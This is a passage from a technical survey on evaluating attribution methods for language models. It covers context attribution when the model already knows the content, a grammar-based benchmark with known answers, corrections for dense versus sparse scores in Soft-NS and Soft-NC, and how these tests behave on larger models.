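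Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) object in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that a sentence can get a score near zero either because it is irrelevant or because the model already learned the same information in training. Removing the sentence can't distinguish these cases, and neither can a test based on the answer's probability after removal.

To study this, they fine-tuned models on one collection of cybersecurity documents. They then built 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from that collection and three from another that the models had not seen in fine-tuning. They measured three things:

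- how much of the accuracy gained from the full context remains when the model sees only the top-ranked passages;
- how much of that gain disappears when those passages are removed;
- how well the ranking from the original model agrees with the ranking from the fine-tuned one.

With Llama-3-8B, keeping only TracLLM's top passage preserved half of the gain, and removing that passage lost three quarters of it. For ContextCite, both figures were 38%. These ratios are rough. Those for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are all multiples of one eighth, so the gain was probably small. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the two models' rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 for the four methods tested, compared with an average of about 0.3 for two unrelated rankings of six passages.

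Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods are unfaithful when the model has already learned the content. That conclusion follows only under their definition, in which a passage should score highly if its content supports the answer, wherever the model learned that content. Under the contributive definition, a passage should score near zero if the model would have given the same answer without it, so its score should change once the model has learned the content. The low agreement is then partly correct behaviour. Even so, as they warn, software that discards low-scoring passages may remove the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

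Their tests also remove passages, so the objection about removal still applies. But the tests measure whether the answer is right instead of the probability of a particular wording.

### A benchmark with known answers

Grammar offers a way to test attributions without removing anything. In "The keys to the old cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural. If the target is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", most of the score should fall on "keys".

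Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, built a benchmark of 29,000 natural sentences on this principle. They used a parser to find each verb's subject and scored only sentences where the model chose the right verb form. One of the methods, ALTI-Logit, splits the logit among the tokens that each attention block read from, but doesn't trace the feed-forward blocks any further back. The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject:

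| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CP-LRP | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| ALTI-Logit | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Random | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

On the Llama models, AttnLRP is clearly best and the plain gradient is again close to random. The removal tests agree on these two points, which matters because this test has none of the problems of removal. But on GPT-2, ALTI-Logit is best and AttnLRP is third. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ so much. One obvious difference is that Llama has gated feed-forward blocks, and AttnLRP has a rule for them.

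Even with known answers, the choice of metric can reverse the ranking of methods. One of the four measures counts a token as correct if it is in the subject and has a positive score, or is outside the subject and has a zero or negative score. Under this measure, input-times-gradient came first on all the Llama and GPT-2 models, with about 0.51 on Llama, while AttnLRP scored 0.33 to 0.41, worse than random. The measure is valid only if no word outside the subject helps the model. If a faithful method gives small positive scores to the surrounding words, each of them is counted as incorrect.

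The known answers can be wrong, too. An earlier benchmark of this type marked the first subject in each sentence as the answer, even when the verb belonged to a later one. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 Small from about 0.60 to 0.81 on another of the measures. Grammar determines which word the model should use, but the model could get the verb right from a different nearby word, such as "both". The benchmark's sentences are also far simpler than a report of 8,192 tokens, so a good result is best seen as a minimum requirement.

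### Dense and sparse scores

Some methods give a few words high scores and the rest almost nothing, while others spread their scores widely. This difference can distort tests that use the size of the scores.

Soft-NS and Soft-NC, two measures from 2024, were designed to damage the input less than removing every word above a score threshold. Soft-NS keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, so a word with a score of 0.9 is kept nine times out of ten, and measures how well the prediction is preserved. Soft-NC keeps each word with a probability of one minus its score, so high-scoring words tend to disappear, and measures how far the prediction moves.

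A method that assigns higher attribution scores overall keeps more of the text, which can inflate its Soft-NS result. On IMDb with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, Integrated Gradients kept 18 and Value Zeroing kept 8. Random scores got 0.132 on Soft-NS, ahead of Integrated Gradients at 0.089 and every other method except the paper's own, Grad-ELLM, which kept 62 words.

*Faithfulness Evaluation* corrects this by raising all of a method's scores to the power that makes their average equal a set target. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 average 0.4. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.01, which average 0.27. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words, without any change in the order of its scores. The test repeats this for 19 targets from 5% to 95%, with 15 random samples for each. Both measures together take 570 passes, or nearly four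 minutes for one target token in the running example.

After the correction, random scores drop to last place on Soft-NS, with an average of 0.43 over five datasets. The other methods score between 0.46 and 0.51, too close to identify the best one. The plain gradient scores 0.50, though Jantsch and colleagues found it near random on the same model. The two results roughly agree on IMDb, the task they share, where the gradient scores 0.57 and random scores 0.55. The gradient's larger leads over random come from BoolQ and free text generation.

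Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, has the highest average Soft-NC score at 0.92, compared with 0.77 for attention and 0.78 for random. But its lead depends on BoolQ, where scores run from 1.6 to 2.4, while no score on any other dataset exceeds 0.82. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, behind attention and Value Zeroing at 0.57 each, and random averages 0.50. This makes the evidence for Grad-ELLM much weaker than the evidence for the correction.

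The rankings also change with the type of removal. When the test deletes words in order and counts how often the predicted label flips, Value Zeroing comes first on Llama, but on the corrected Soft-NC, with BoolQ included, it falls slightly below random. In the paper's example curves for single sentences from film reviews, most methods beat random only when the target is at least half of the words. Nobody knows yet whether the models need that much context or whether the methods put their top words in the wrong order.

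### Larger models

Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan on three sizes of MAGMA, a model that describes images, and compared AtMan's scores with outlines people had drawn around the objects. Mean average precision fell from 65.5 with 6 billion weights to 64.8 with 13 billion and 63.6 with 30 billion, although the larger models were slightly better at their tasks. Deiseroth and colleagues suggest that larger models may reach their answers in more complex ways, so there is no reason to expect their explanations to match human outlines more closely. This small decline is in how plausible the explanations look to people, and it doesn't show that AtMan became less faithful to the model.

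Removal tests on larger language models give mixed results. On Known 1000 with Qwen2.5-32B, LTP scored 31.0 and the random baseline 9.8, a slightly wider gap than on Llama-3.1-8B. Input-times-gradient scored 5.4, below the baseline.

The largest model in the 2026 comparisons on input tokens is Llama-3.1-70B, which *Faithfulness Evaluation* tested with 4-bit weights. On the corrected Soft-NS, all methods stayed well above random, and raw attention came first with 0.62 against 0.51. On Soft-NC, again leaving out BoolQ, the lead of input-times-gradient over random shrank from 0.046 on the 8B model to 0.003 on the 70B model, while attention's lead fell only from 0.065 to 0.055. Gradients may well get noisier in a model with 80 layers instead of 32, but the 4-bit weights could also be responsible, and one pair of models isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

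A model with seventy billion weights is much smaller than the largest current models. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many, though it uses only 104 billion of them for each token. K3 also routes tokens through experts, which may matter more than its size, because the evidence on explaining such models comes mainly from Mixtral in 2024. The texts are also short. An IMDb review of 500 characters is about 130 tokens long, while people now give models whole reports and let them reason for thousands of tokens.

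The tests need little enough computation to run on a model as large as K3. A pass through K3 takes about 13 times as many operations as one through Llama-3.1-8B, so removal curves with 40 passes would take the equivalent of three and a half minutes on the GPU assumed here, spread over many GPUs. They need no backward pass, and if the test deletes sentences, ordinary inference software can run them. Producing the scores to be tested is harder, because backward methods need software that few of the largest open models have. Outsiders can't compute gradients or relevance for closed models at all, so only the companies that run these models can find out whether those methods still work.
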